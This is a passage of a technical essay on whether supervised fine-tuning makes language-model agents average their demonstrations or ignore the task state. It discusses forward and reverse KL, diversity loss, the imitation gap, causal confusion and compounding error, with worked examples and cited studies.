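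Chan and colleagues' results support a narrower version of the first claim, that SFT averages. Minimizing forward KL can put a single bell curve between two good actions, as the Bimodal Bandit illustrates. Their discrete experiments are evidence against extending this result to a model that chooses from a list, at least to the extent that those tasks are representative.

The paper offers even less support for the second claim, that averaging detaches an output from the task state. The Bimodal Bandit has only one state, so its policy has no separate states to mix up. In Switch-Stay, the policy has a separate mean and width for each of the two states, so training could not blend actions from different states. The maze policy used one network for all positions, which could in principle respond too little to where the agent is. But Chan and colleagues measured how often the agent reached each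 exit, not whether its actions depended on its position.

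## Whether the averaging argument holds for language models

A language model lacks the restriction that makes a bell curve average, because it gives every token its own probability at each step. It can put about 60% on one word, about 40% on another and almost nothing on the rest. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fitted two kinds of model to the same sort of two-peak target. The single bell curve behaved as in the two-peak example above, but a model with a separate probability for each option reproduced both peaks under either divergence. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the two divergences made almost no difference when their agents chose from a list.

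*Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on distillation (training a "student" model to match a "teacher"), also limits its two-peak diagram to a student with one peak and limited capacity. Other papers on language models omit this condition. According to *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025), forward KL leaves a model in "intermediate regions" between the teacher's peaks, where there are typically no sensible outputs. *KDFP* (2026) associates mean-seeking with "diverse but potentially nonsensical responses". *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses "mass-covering" and "mean-seeking" as synonyms, although it describes only mass-covering behaviour.

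### Two valid repairs

Suppose that when the coordinate search fails, 60% of demonstrators write "Call the replacement" and 40% write "Ask the user". Both repairs are good. A mass-covering model produces each about as often as the demonstrators do.

A language model would produce an average only if it couldn't use the words it had already written. If it sampled each word independently, like the model in Minka's two-variable example, it would write "Call the user" 24% of the time and "Ask the replacement" another 24%. But each word a language model predicts depends on the words before it, so after "Call the" it can give "replacement" a probability near 100%.

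Decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, has a different effect. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it always produces "Call the replacement", even though the model assigns the other repair a 40% probability.

| Behaviour | "Call the replacement" | "Ask the user" | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-covering, sampled | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Mean-seeking, words chosen separately | 36% | 16% | 48% |
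| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding can miss the most common response. If 40% of demonstrators wrote "Call the replacement", 30% wrote "Ask the user" and 30% wrote "Ask the operator", greedy decoding would start with "Ask", because 60% of the responses start with that word.

An agent's repetition of one familiar, safe sentence is poor evidence of averaging. That sentence may be the most common one in the training data, whereas an average would often be a sentence that no demonstrator wrote.

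### How closely a low loss ties the model to its demonstrations

With enough data and capacity, the ideal SFT solution is the 60/40 mixture. The gradient of forward KL with respect to a token's score is the model's probability minus the target's, so the gradient for "Call" is zero when the model gives it a probability of 60%.

An imperfect model can still drop or blend answers, but only at a cost. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, which contains the proof that this cost has no upper limit, also gives a formula for its minimum. If a group of responses has probability a in the data and b in the model, then

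forward KL ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

Cutting the probability of "Ask the user" from 40% to 1% adds at least 1.18 to the penalty. Cutting that of a repair from 1% to 0.01% adds only 0.04, so the penalty preserves common answers much better than rare ones.

The formula also gives a limit on blending. If the group contains every response that demonstrators would write, a is 1 and the forward KL is at least log(1/b). A model with a forward KL of D can therefore give all other responses, including blends, a combined probability of at most 1 − exp(−D), which is 1% when D is 0.01. But a low loss per token does not rule out blending in a long reply, because D adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens makes D equal to 2, which raises the limit to 86%.

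*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that after pretraining and SFT, a language model's entropy matches its cross-entropy loss. The loss is the demonstrators' entropy plus the forward KL, so a model that fits imperfectly should be more varied than its demonstrators. However, most experiments have found that fine-tuned models are less varied than the models they started from.

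### Evidence that SFT narrows outputs

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) explains the narrowing with a four-token example. The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third. One training step changes their scores in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The score of every alternative falls, including reasonable ones such as "tea" where the demonstrator wrote "coffee". Repeated steps push the third token's probability toward 100%.

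Training keeps transferring probability to one token indefinitely only if that token follows the context every time. If 60% of demonstrators choose one token and 40% choose another, the updates balance when the model assigns the tokens those same probabilities. Li and colleagues describe the case where a context has several good continuations but the data contain only one.

Their alternative, GEM, takes probability mainly from the strongest competing tokens. In its simplest form, it stops once the demonstrated token is the most probable. Li and colleagues linked GEM to reverse KL with an entropy bonus. Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. At the optimum, the model's unsharpened probabilities are flatter than those in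 the data. With the sharpening parameter at 0.5, for example, our 60/40 split becomes 55/45. GEM can thus keep outputs varied while following a forward-KL gradient.

Klypa and Cherednichenko also fine-tuned six models on a general set of instructions using ordinary cross-entropy. They measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Mistral-12B, overlap rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on brief instructions. Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and quality ratings rose in all 12. They attribute the increase in overlap to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining.

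*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares released checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, and finds that diversity loss varied greatly with the SFT data. After SFT on outputs from two teacher models, the reasoning version had 62% less diversity of meaning than the base model, averaged over 15 tasks. The version that answers directly had 38% less after SFT on data from more sources, but it started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

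In creative writing, the fully trained reasoning model used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were much more similar to one another in meaning. This resembles advice that is fluent but varies little in content. Some of the lost diversity reflected an improvement. On one coding benchmark, only 38% of the drop was narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from making fewer errors. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models told less varied stories than base models, and that the larger ones usually varied least. Its comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

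Comparing an SFT model with its base model cannot show that SFT failed to match its demonstrations, because even a perfect fit would reduce variety if the demonstrated answers vary less than general web text. These studies also measured how similar the outputs were to each other, but did not check whether any output fell between two demonstrated responses.

### One reference answer for each prompt

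Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, argue that the usual format of SFT data causes narrowing. A typical dataset has one response per prompt, so the target gives that response 100% probability and valid alternatives receive no positive training signal. This is compatible with the heavy penalty for dropping a mode, which applies only to modes in the data. If the only demonstration for a prompt calls the replacement tool, the loss does not penalise the model for never asking the user. Khan and colleagues add that SFT need not collapse onto one answer. They expect this risk when capacity is limited or training continues after the model has stopped generalising.

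On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, SFT raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 48.1% to 62.4%, while the entropy of the final answers over repeated attempts fell from 2.45 to 0.85. Higher accuracy explains only part of this drop. A model that is right more often gives fewer different answers to such problems, but reinforcement learning reached 63.5% accuracy with an entropy of 1.35. After reinforcement learning, the model also solved 73.9% of problems at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 66.0% after SFT.

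The fine-tuned model was probably overtrained. In a separate training log, the same one-attempt accuracy of 62.4% appears at step 5,000. By then the loss on the training examples had fallen to 0.04, but the loss on new problems had risen from its minimum of 0.44 to 0.98. Forward KL on new problems was rising, so this narrowing accompanied a worse fit to the distribution the examples came from. To remedy this, Khan and colleagues keep the forward-KL loss and add responses from earlier checkpoints as targets.

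The most direct test compares models with the people they imitate. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. If people split 60/40 between two answers, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that splits 99/1, it is 0.98, so the ratio of the model's chance to the people's is 1.88. A ratio above 1 means that the model's responses are too uniform, and below 1 that they are too varied.

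They show that SFT on a limited sample has no built-in tendency in either direction. Random variation between training runs and the squared size of the model's average error both raise the expected ratio. But that error can also take probability away from the target's common answers, which lowers the ratio. They also prove that the gap between the model's and the target's chance of a match is at most the square root of the forward KL. Training that makes forward KL low enough therefore has to restore the right amount of variety, but the bound is uninformative once forward KL reaches 1.

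Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three models started out too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started near the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey with small datasets before recovering with larger ones. With more than about 3,000 examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level. On human-written programs, where the ratio compares program structure, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

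These results are good evidence that ordinary SFT can reproduce a varied population. They are weaker evidence against blending, because a survey answer is a single choice and measuring how similar programs are does not test whether they work.

Having few examples is therefore a proven cause of distorted variety, but the distortion in these experiments was mostly toward too few answers. With our 60/40 split, two responses per prompt would show only one of the repairs 52% of the time, and four responses would do so 16% of the time. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, analyse this choice. For N prompts with K responses each, they split the variance of the measured loss into two parts:

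variance = (variation between prompts) / N + (variation within prompts) / NK

More responses per prompt reduce only the second part. They help most when answers vary widely and new prompts are expensive. Near-duplicate prompts can have the same effect. If the same tool fails in hundreds of similar tasks, the dataset may contain both repairs even with one response per task.

For the averaging claim to hold, a shortage of examples would have to make a model merge answers from different situations. This is a separate hypothesis about states the model has not seen or does not use.

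### Limited capacity and long outputs

The best theoretical case for averaging in text comes from limits on a model's capacity. A standard language model summarises its context as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and scores each possible next word by comparing the hidden state with that word's embedding, which is another list of numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if these lists are too short for the variety of distributions in the language, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates this limit for current designs.

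*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives an example with four words, crediting Chang and McCallum (2022) with the general result. The embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the scores must satisfy

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

Suppose the right next word is "king" half the time and "woman" the other half. The equation prevents the model from giving those words 50% each and "queen" and "man" nothing. Among these four words, forward KL is lowest when each gets 25%, so half of the outputs are words that no demonstrator used. Reading earlier words does not remove this limit, because it applies to a single prediction.

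A language model can mathematically have this problem, but none of the three papers shows that it makes an agent's advice vague. Real embeddings are much longer than this example needs, and the survey experiments found no capacity limit that kept small models from matching human variety.

The gap may matter more in distillation, where a small student imitates a much larger teacher. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues for the contrast between the two divergences. It accepts that both have the same optimum under ideal conditions, but adds that sufficient capacity and exact optimisation are rare in practice. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) says only that limited capacity could make the student's probabilities too diffuse.

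A model might also get every token nearly right and still join incompatible pieces over a long reply. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) warns of "mode-averaging" in text under forward KL. The 86% limit calculated earlier allows for this kind of blending but doesn't predict it. Blending across whole replies remains a conjecture until someone samples many replies and counts those that combine two demonstrated plans.

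### Small updates

Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that SFT usually stops before the model reaches the minimum of its loss. The model may then keep some of its old behaviour, including generic advice. This would mix the old behaviour with the demonstrations, rather than average the demonstrations with each other. The idea that this mixing explains ungrounded instructions is also conjecture.

The direction of KL matters little when the model is already close to the target. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* shows that the forward and reverse gradients agree to first order in that case. If our model gives "Call" a probability of 55% and the target is 60%, forward KL pushes the score for "Call" up with a strength of 0.050 and reverse KL with 0.051.

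The direction of the KL divergence matters more when the model has a lot to learn. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match a teacher version of itself, changing only the direction. On tool use, forward KL reached 66.3% accuracy and reverse KL 55.7%. On recent news that the model did not know, the scores were 38% and 11%. Reverse KL only weakly pushes a model toward responses it almost never gives, which may explain why the model barely learned the unfamiliar facts. If forward KL generally blurred tool calls, we would expect it to score lower than reverse KL on tool use.

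### Reverse KL in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty is a reverse-KL method, so by the textbook account it should pick one mode and drop the others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this does not hold for flexible models. At the optimum, the policy matches its whole target distribution, so it keeps several answers if the target contains several. We therefore have to look at the target to predict how varied the policy's answers will be.

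Lambert's formula for the target, in which β is the strength of the penalty, gives two responses, 1 and 2, probabilities in the ratio

(starting probability of 1 / starting probability of 2) × exp[(reward of 1 − reward of 2) / β]

Suppose the starting model has our 60/40 split. If both repairs earn the same reward, the optimum remains 60/40 for every β, so nothing pushes the policy onto one mode. If calling the replacement earns 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the split becomes 80/20. If β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same difference multiplies the ratio by about 10⁴³. Practically all of the target's probability is then on calling the replacement, so a policy that always does so has found the correct optimum.

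Reinforcement learning with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to SFT. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that its gradient is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The optimal policy under this penalty can also concentrate its probability on a few responses. To keep several good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold has the same target probability.

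*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every action some probability, which it describes as preventing mode collapse. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would satisfy the theorem, and no user would ever see it.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, put more of the blame on reverse KL, which they say ties the policy to answers that the starting model already favours. They give the same formula for the optimum as GX-Chen and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about training with a limited number of attempts, where a correct repair that the starting model almost never produces may never appear, so training cannot reward it. Lee and colleagues don't recommend a forward-KL penalty either, because they find that it puts probability on responses that earn no reward.

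*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. Without that penalty, a policy loses average reward whenever it uses a repair that scores even slightly below the best one.

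## How a fluent instruction loses its link to the task state

The studies of narrowing compared outputs for a single prompt, so they don't settle whether averaging detaches an output from the task state, which is the second claim in the criticism of SFT. Training can weaken this link in at least four ways, and only the first involves averaging. The model may be unable to tell states apart, the state may affect too little of the loss, something else in the text may predict the demonstrations as well as the state does, or the agent's own mistakes may lead it to states that no demonstration covers.

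### Measuring dependence on the state

Let X be the instruction, S the task state and Y the output. The conditional mutual information between output and state is

I(Y; S | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | S, X)

The first entropy measures how much the outputs for an instruction vary when the state also varies, and the second measures how much they vary when we fix the state. If the state makes no difference to the outputs, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

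Suppose the coordinate search fails in half of our test cases. If an agent always continues its plan after a success and never after a failure, the mutual information between the search result and its decision to continue is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it continues 90% of the time after a success and 80% after a failure, the mutual information is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that does the reverse of the first, continuing only after failures, would also have 0.69 nats, so the measure shows whether the output depends on the state but not whether the agent responds correctly.

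The practical test is a state swap, which changes the state but not the instruction, as in the map example. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, ran such a state-swap test in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They edited what the agent reads at fixed points in a game so that the right next action changed, and measured

responsiveness = ± [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

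where A is the set of actions whose correctness changed. The sign is positive if the edit should make those actions more likely and negative if it should make them less likely. An agent that follows the edit scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. As a control, they added irrelevant objects or reordered the objects in a list.

The strongest agent tested, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 91.8% of unfamiliar games. But its responsiveness was only 0.03 when "Nothing happens." replaced the report of a successful action. A high success rate could hide this because the game requires so little observation. A script that searches places in a fixed order, and checks only whether the target is there, solved every unfamiliar game.

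The same agent still solved 74.6% of the games when Chen and Chen emptied every observation. It could because the game also lists the actions currently allowed, and "take bowl" appears in the list only when there is a bowl to take. When both the observations and the list were degraded, the agent solved 23.9%. A swap test therefore has to change every part of the input that reveals the state. In the retired-tool example, we would have to change the list of available tools as well as the error message.

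*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) estimates the mutual information between prompts and the reasoning a model generates for them. The method generates reasoning for each prompt in a batch, then calculates the probability the model assigns to that reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its prompt, the original prompt should usually give it the highest probability. If the model writes the same kind of reasoning for every prompt, the original ranks first only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. To isolate the effect of the task state, one would use prompts that share an instruction but differ in state.

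Wang, Gui and colleagues found that models can produce varied reasoning for each prompt while hardly adapting it to the prompt, which they call template collapse. Entropy cannot reveal this because it measures only the variation within each prompt. Their models and Chen and Chen's agents learned through reinforcement learning, so weak dependence on the input is not unique to supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute the collapse to prompts for which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. Such prompts provide little information about which response is better, so penalties that apply equally to all inputs dominate the update.

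### Averaging over states the model cannot tell apart

In a hypothetical example, a program fails for one of three equally likely reasons: a wrong port, an expired key or a full disk. In each state, demonstrators give the specific fix 60% of the time and otherwise write "check the configuration and retry". A model that cannot tell the states apart learns the average of the three response distributions, which gives each specific fix a probability of 20% and the generic advice 40%.

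| Response | Wrong port | Expired key | Full disk | Model blind to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the port | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Renew the key | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear the disk | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Check the configuration and retry | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Greedy decoding then produces the generic line every time, although it is not the most likely answer in any state. This is the behaviour that critics of SFT describe, where the advice sounds sensible but is the same whatever has gone wrong. If the model samples instead, it gives the right fix 20% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time.

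The model averages probabilities over states instead of blending several answers to one state. Reverse KL would not help, because if the blind model gave any probability to changing the port, its reverse divergence would be infinite in the other two states, where no demonstrator does that. The best blind model under reverse KL therefore always gives the generic line, even when it samples.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. Let s be the full state, which the teacher may use, and let o = f(s) be the part that the student sees. Training the student with the cross-entropy loss leads to

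π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o]

The student's policy is the teacher's policy averaged over all the states that look the same to the student. The proof assumes that the student can represent every policy based on what it sees, so this averaging happens even in a perfectly flexible model. This differs from the averaging that comes from fitting a single bell curve.

Averaging produces a safe generic output only when demonstrators use the same one in many states, as in the table. In other cases, the average is not always a cautious action. In one example, an agent that can see only a short distance starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it is close enough to an end to see what is there. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn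 back if the goal was missing, but the teacher never needs to do this.

When a teacher can see more than the student, its demonstrations also leave out the steps that would teach the student to find the missing information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes this point about exploration, which a teacher with privileged information never demonstrates. Likewise, a person who already knows that the disk is full might write a demonstration that clears it without first checking how much space is left.

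This averaging disappears if the student sees everything the teacher uses and has learned to use it. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. A language-model agent usually has the error message in its history, but it may not be able to use it.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model cannot connect certain questions with their answers, it can still lower its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among those questions. They call the resulting prediction a "blind guess" because it is the same for every such question. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while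 the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved toward the even split between B and C.

In a second experiment, a model was trained on a trivia dataset whose unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalised as much as a wrong answer, and abstained when it carried no penalty. These experiments tested single answers to factual questions rather than an agent's actions, but they show how a model can fall back on a stock response when it cannot use its input. If demonstrators write "check the configuration and retry" whenever a log is hard to interpret, an agent could learn to do the same.

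### The state's small share of the loss

A model that has access to the state and can interpret it may still reduce its loss only slightly by using it. The lowest possible average loss for a response is H(Y | S, X) with the state and H(Y | X) without it. The difference is I(Y; S | X), the mutual information between response and state in the demonstrations, given X. Ignoring the state raises the average loss of an otherwise perfectly fitted model by exactly this amount. In the table above, it is 0.6 × ln 3, or about 0.66 nats per response.

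In a second illustration, the agent writes a 40-token reply in which only one token, such as the name of the tool to call, depends on the state. That token has three equally likely values. A model that ignores the state can predict the other 39 tokens as well as any model could, and it gives each of the three values a probability of one third. Ignoring the state adds ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, to the reply's total loss. That is only 0.027 nats per token on average, but the model chooses the wrong action two times in three.

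The loss penalizes a wrong tool name like any other unlikely word, whatever its consequences. A developer who watched only the average loss per token might not notice whether a model uses the state. The reply would sound equally fluent either way, because 39 of its 40 tokens don't depend on the state.

However, even with a small share of the loss, this token still pushes the model to use the state, given enough varied data and long enough training. In each example, the gradient pushes the score of the correct value up by two thirds and the scores of the other two down by one third each. Over the three states, these pushes cancel for any parameter that affects the reply in the same way in every state. To lower the loss further, training has to change parameters that connect the token to the state. As the other 39 tokens become easy to predict, their gradients shrink, while this token's gradient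 remains.

Training puts less pressure on the model to use the task state when the states that matter are rare. If the search fails in only 2% of demonstrations, and one token in the reply records whether it succeeded, ignoring the result raises the loss by about 0.1 nats per reply, or 0.0025 per token. A model that always writes the "success" token is right 98% of the time but wrong whenever the search failed. If no demonstration contains a failure, ignoring the result does not raise the loss.

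In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) share Lv and colleagues' suspicion that agents learn from clean demonstrations much like this last case. Such data would teach a model to look for particular information, but not to notice unexpected information. To test whether agents notice surprises, they added complete solutions to the environments of standard benchmarks. In 97.54% of attempts on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b read documentation for a command that returns the solution. It used the command in 0.53% of attempts.

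The agents could use a solution if they attended to it. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, they succeeded much more often when the solution was in the user's prompt or in their first reasoning step. But the experiment cannot show that clean demonstrations made the agents ignore solutions, since models such as gpt-oss-120b also learn by reinforcement learning. Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of SFT to correct this. One selected runs with curious first turns, another removed and restored files partway through a task, and the third added disruptive turns that the agent had to recover from. None made agents use the solutions more often, so adding some surprises to the demonstrations is not always enough.

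### Shortcuts that predict the demonstrations

Suppose an agent starts the map task by writing a plan: find the coordinates, convert them to an address, read off the district. If every demonstrated search succeeds, the next action always matches the next item in the plan. A model that copies from the plan then has the same loss as one that checks the search result first, because the two behave differently only after a search fails.

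de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe this kind of mistake in driving. A model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an excellent predictor of braking in the demonstrations, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so it never prompts the model to start. A model trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to look at the pedestrian instead, and drives well. More information leads to worse driving because it offers a shortcut.

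They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In every case, policies with and without this input had almost no error on demonstrations held out from training. But those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed completely. In Pong, these policies predicted the expert's moves better than the others did but scored lower in the game.

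De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier study of simulated driving that show the same contrast. The study's policies differed only in whether their input included the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

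The policy with the lower prediction error drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing on new demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the "copycat problem" when a policy reads its history and repeats its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups this with other failures, including driving policies that keep a stopped car stopped and robot policies that ignore their instructions. In the robot system it studies, part of the correct output already appears in the input, so copying solves the training problem exactly, and more data of the same kind cannot remove the copying. The paper also notes that some researchers deny that causal confusion explains these failures and instead blame the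 difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy's own actions create.

A language-model agent reads its own earlier actions and plans at every step, so it can easily copy from them. Copying stops working well when the demonstrations include cases where the plan and the state call for different actions. How much copying hurts performance then depends on how common these cases are, as in the calculation for failed searches.

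Models can also rely on how often things appear together. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study planning as a search for a path through a graph, where each node is a state and each edge a valid move. The training examples are paths to a target node. Assuming that the model bases its prediction only on the target and the current node, they prove that the optimal SFT solution is

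p(next | target, current) = N(target, current, next) / N(target, current)

where N counts how often a combination appears in the training data. If a pair of target and current node never appears, the loss places no constraint on the output, and any distribution is optimal.

The theorem shows that the SFT loss only rewards a model for matching frequencies in states it has seen with the same goal. It does not show that SFT ignores the state, since the current node is part of the formula. If the demonstrations include routes from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, a planner could join the two routes, but the loss doesn't reward a model for doing so. A pretrained model might still join them by generalising from what it already knows, which the theorem doesn't cover.

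Wang, Shen and colleagues tested small one-layer transformers on random graphs and on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. In Blocksworld, every valid move appeared in the training data at least once, but the fine-tuned model learned some of the rare moves poorly. An agent could therefore fail to learn a repair that appears only a few times in its demonstrations.

A shortcut can also lead a model to produce an intermediate result and then disregard it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on geometry solutions that alternate between text and code for drawing a diagram. These models did worse than models fine-tuned on text-only solutions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models learned when to draw a diagram and what it should look like, but not how to use it. In their notation, V is the diagram,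 T the text before it, Y the answer and X the problem, and they propose that

I_data(V; Y | T, X) is much larger than I_model(V; Y | T, X)

In the data, the diagram carries information about the answer, but the model produces the answer almost as if the diagram were not there. The drop in performance fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The SFT loss includes the probability of the answer given the diagram, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would depend on the diagram as much as the answers in the data do. The model's weaker dependence therefore has to come from imperfect learning. If the model can already guess the answer from the text, learning to use the diagram lowers the loss less. An agent would show the same problem if it made a tool call because the demonstrations contain one, then took an action that didn't depend on the result.

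### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

When the agent in the map example writes "Coordinates retrieved" after a failed search, the false statement enters the history that every later step depends on. No careful demonstrator would have produced that history. Sun describes this shift from the demonstrated states to the states the policy reaches as a fundamental challenge of behaviour cloning.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. If a policy makes a mistake with average probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and a task has T steps that cost at most 1 each, then

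cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T in the bound comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step on the expert's path, and one mistake makes every step from then on wrong. In a 20-step task, about 2.0 steps are wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if the policy always recovered at once. Doubling the task to 40 steps more than triples the average, to 7.2. The bound allows an average of up to 4 wrong steps in the 20-step task and 16 in the 40-step task.

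The quadratic growth is a worst case that some problems do reach. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε measures mistakes in the states that the policy itself visits, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert then takes over. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In the map example, u would be small if the agent could call the replacement tool later, and large if it had already sent the user the wrong address.

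Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the classical result is too pessimistic for the loss used in SFT. The older analysis takes the error rate per step as given. Theirs instead bounds how far the policy's complete runs differ from the expert's, which the logarithmic loss controls directly because it adds up over the whole run. They assume that the model can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. With n demonstrated runs, the loss of reward is then at most proportional to

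R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the model can choose from. The length of the task appears only through R. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the number of steps and the bound is linear instead of quadratic. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Their results for generated text were similar but less clear-cut.

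Language-model agents share parameters across steps, which meets one of these conditions. But demonstrators often respond to the same situation in different ways, as with the two repairs for the retired tool. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's choices vary and every step can earn a reward, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They also assume that the environment stays the same after training. If a tool disappears after the demonstrators finish, the agent is in an unfamiliar state before it makes any mistake, and neither bound applies.

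Compounding error explains why an agent may do the wrong thing in an unfamiliar state, but not why its output would be generic. By itself, it could just as well cause erratic actions that change with every detail of the history. The "blind guess" described by Kang and colleagues is one way unfamiliar input could lead to a stock response, but they tested it on questions, not on histories corrupted by the model's own errors.

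A state-swap test can help separate compounding error from the other causes. We would replace a successful search result with a failed one, first in a history that otherwise matches the demonstrations, then in one that already contains one of the agent's mistakes. If the agent responds correctly only in the first case, it has learned to use the search result but stops using it after a mistake. If it ignores the swap in both cases, the problem existed before any error could compound.

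## Experiments on agents trained from demonstrations

Lv and colleagues' OpenAgent experiments were close to a state-swap test on fine-tuned agents. They trained agents in one environment, then changed part of it and measured how the agents coped. The results give clear evidence that SFT can make an agent less responsive to feedback, but Lv and colleagues did not test whether averaging was the cause.

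### The OpenAgent experiments

In their simulated Beijing map environment, Lv and colleagues replaced the names and telephone numbers of places with random strings, so that an agent could not answer from memory. The agent has twelve tools, which look up facts such as a place's coordinates, district or ticket price, or calculate the distance between two points. Answering a question takes one to six tool calls. The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions use different places.

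To make a demonstration, the researchers picked a starting fact and a target answer, worked out a chain of tool calls from one to the other, and had a language model turn the chain into a natural conversation. Every call in these demonstrations succeeds.

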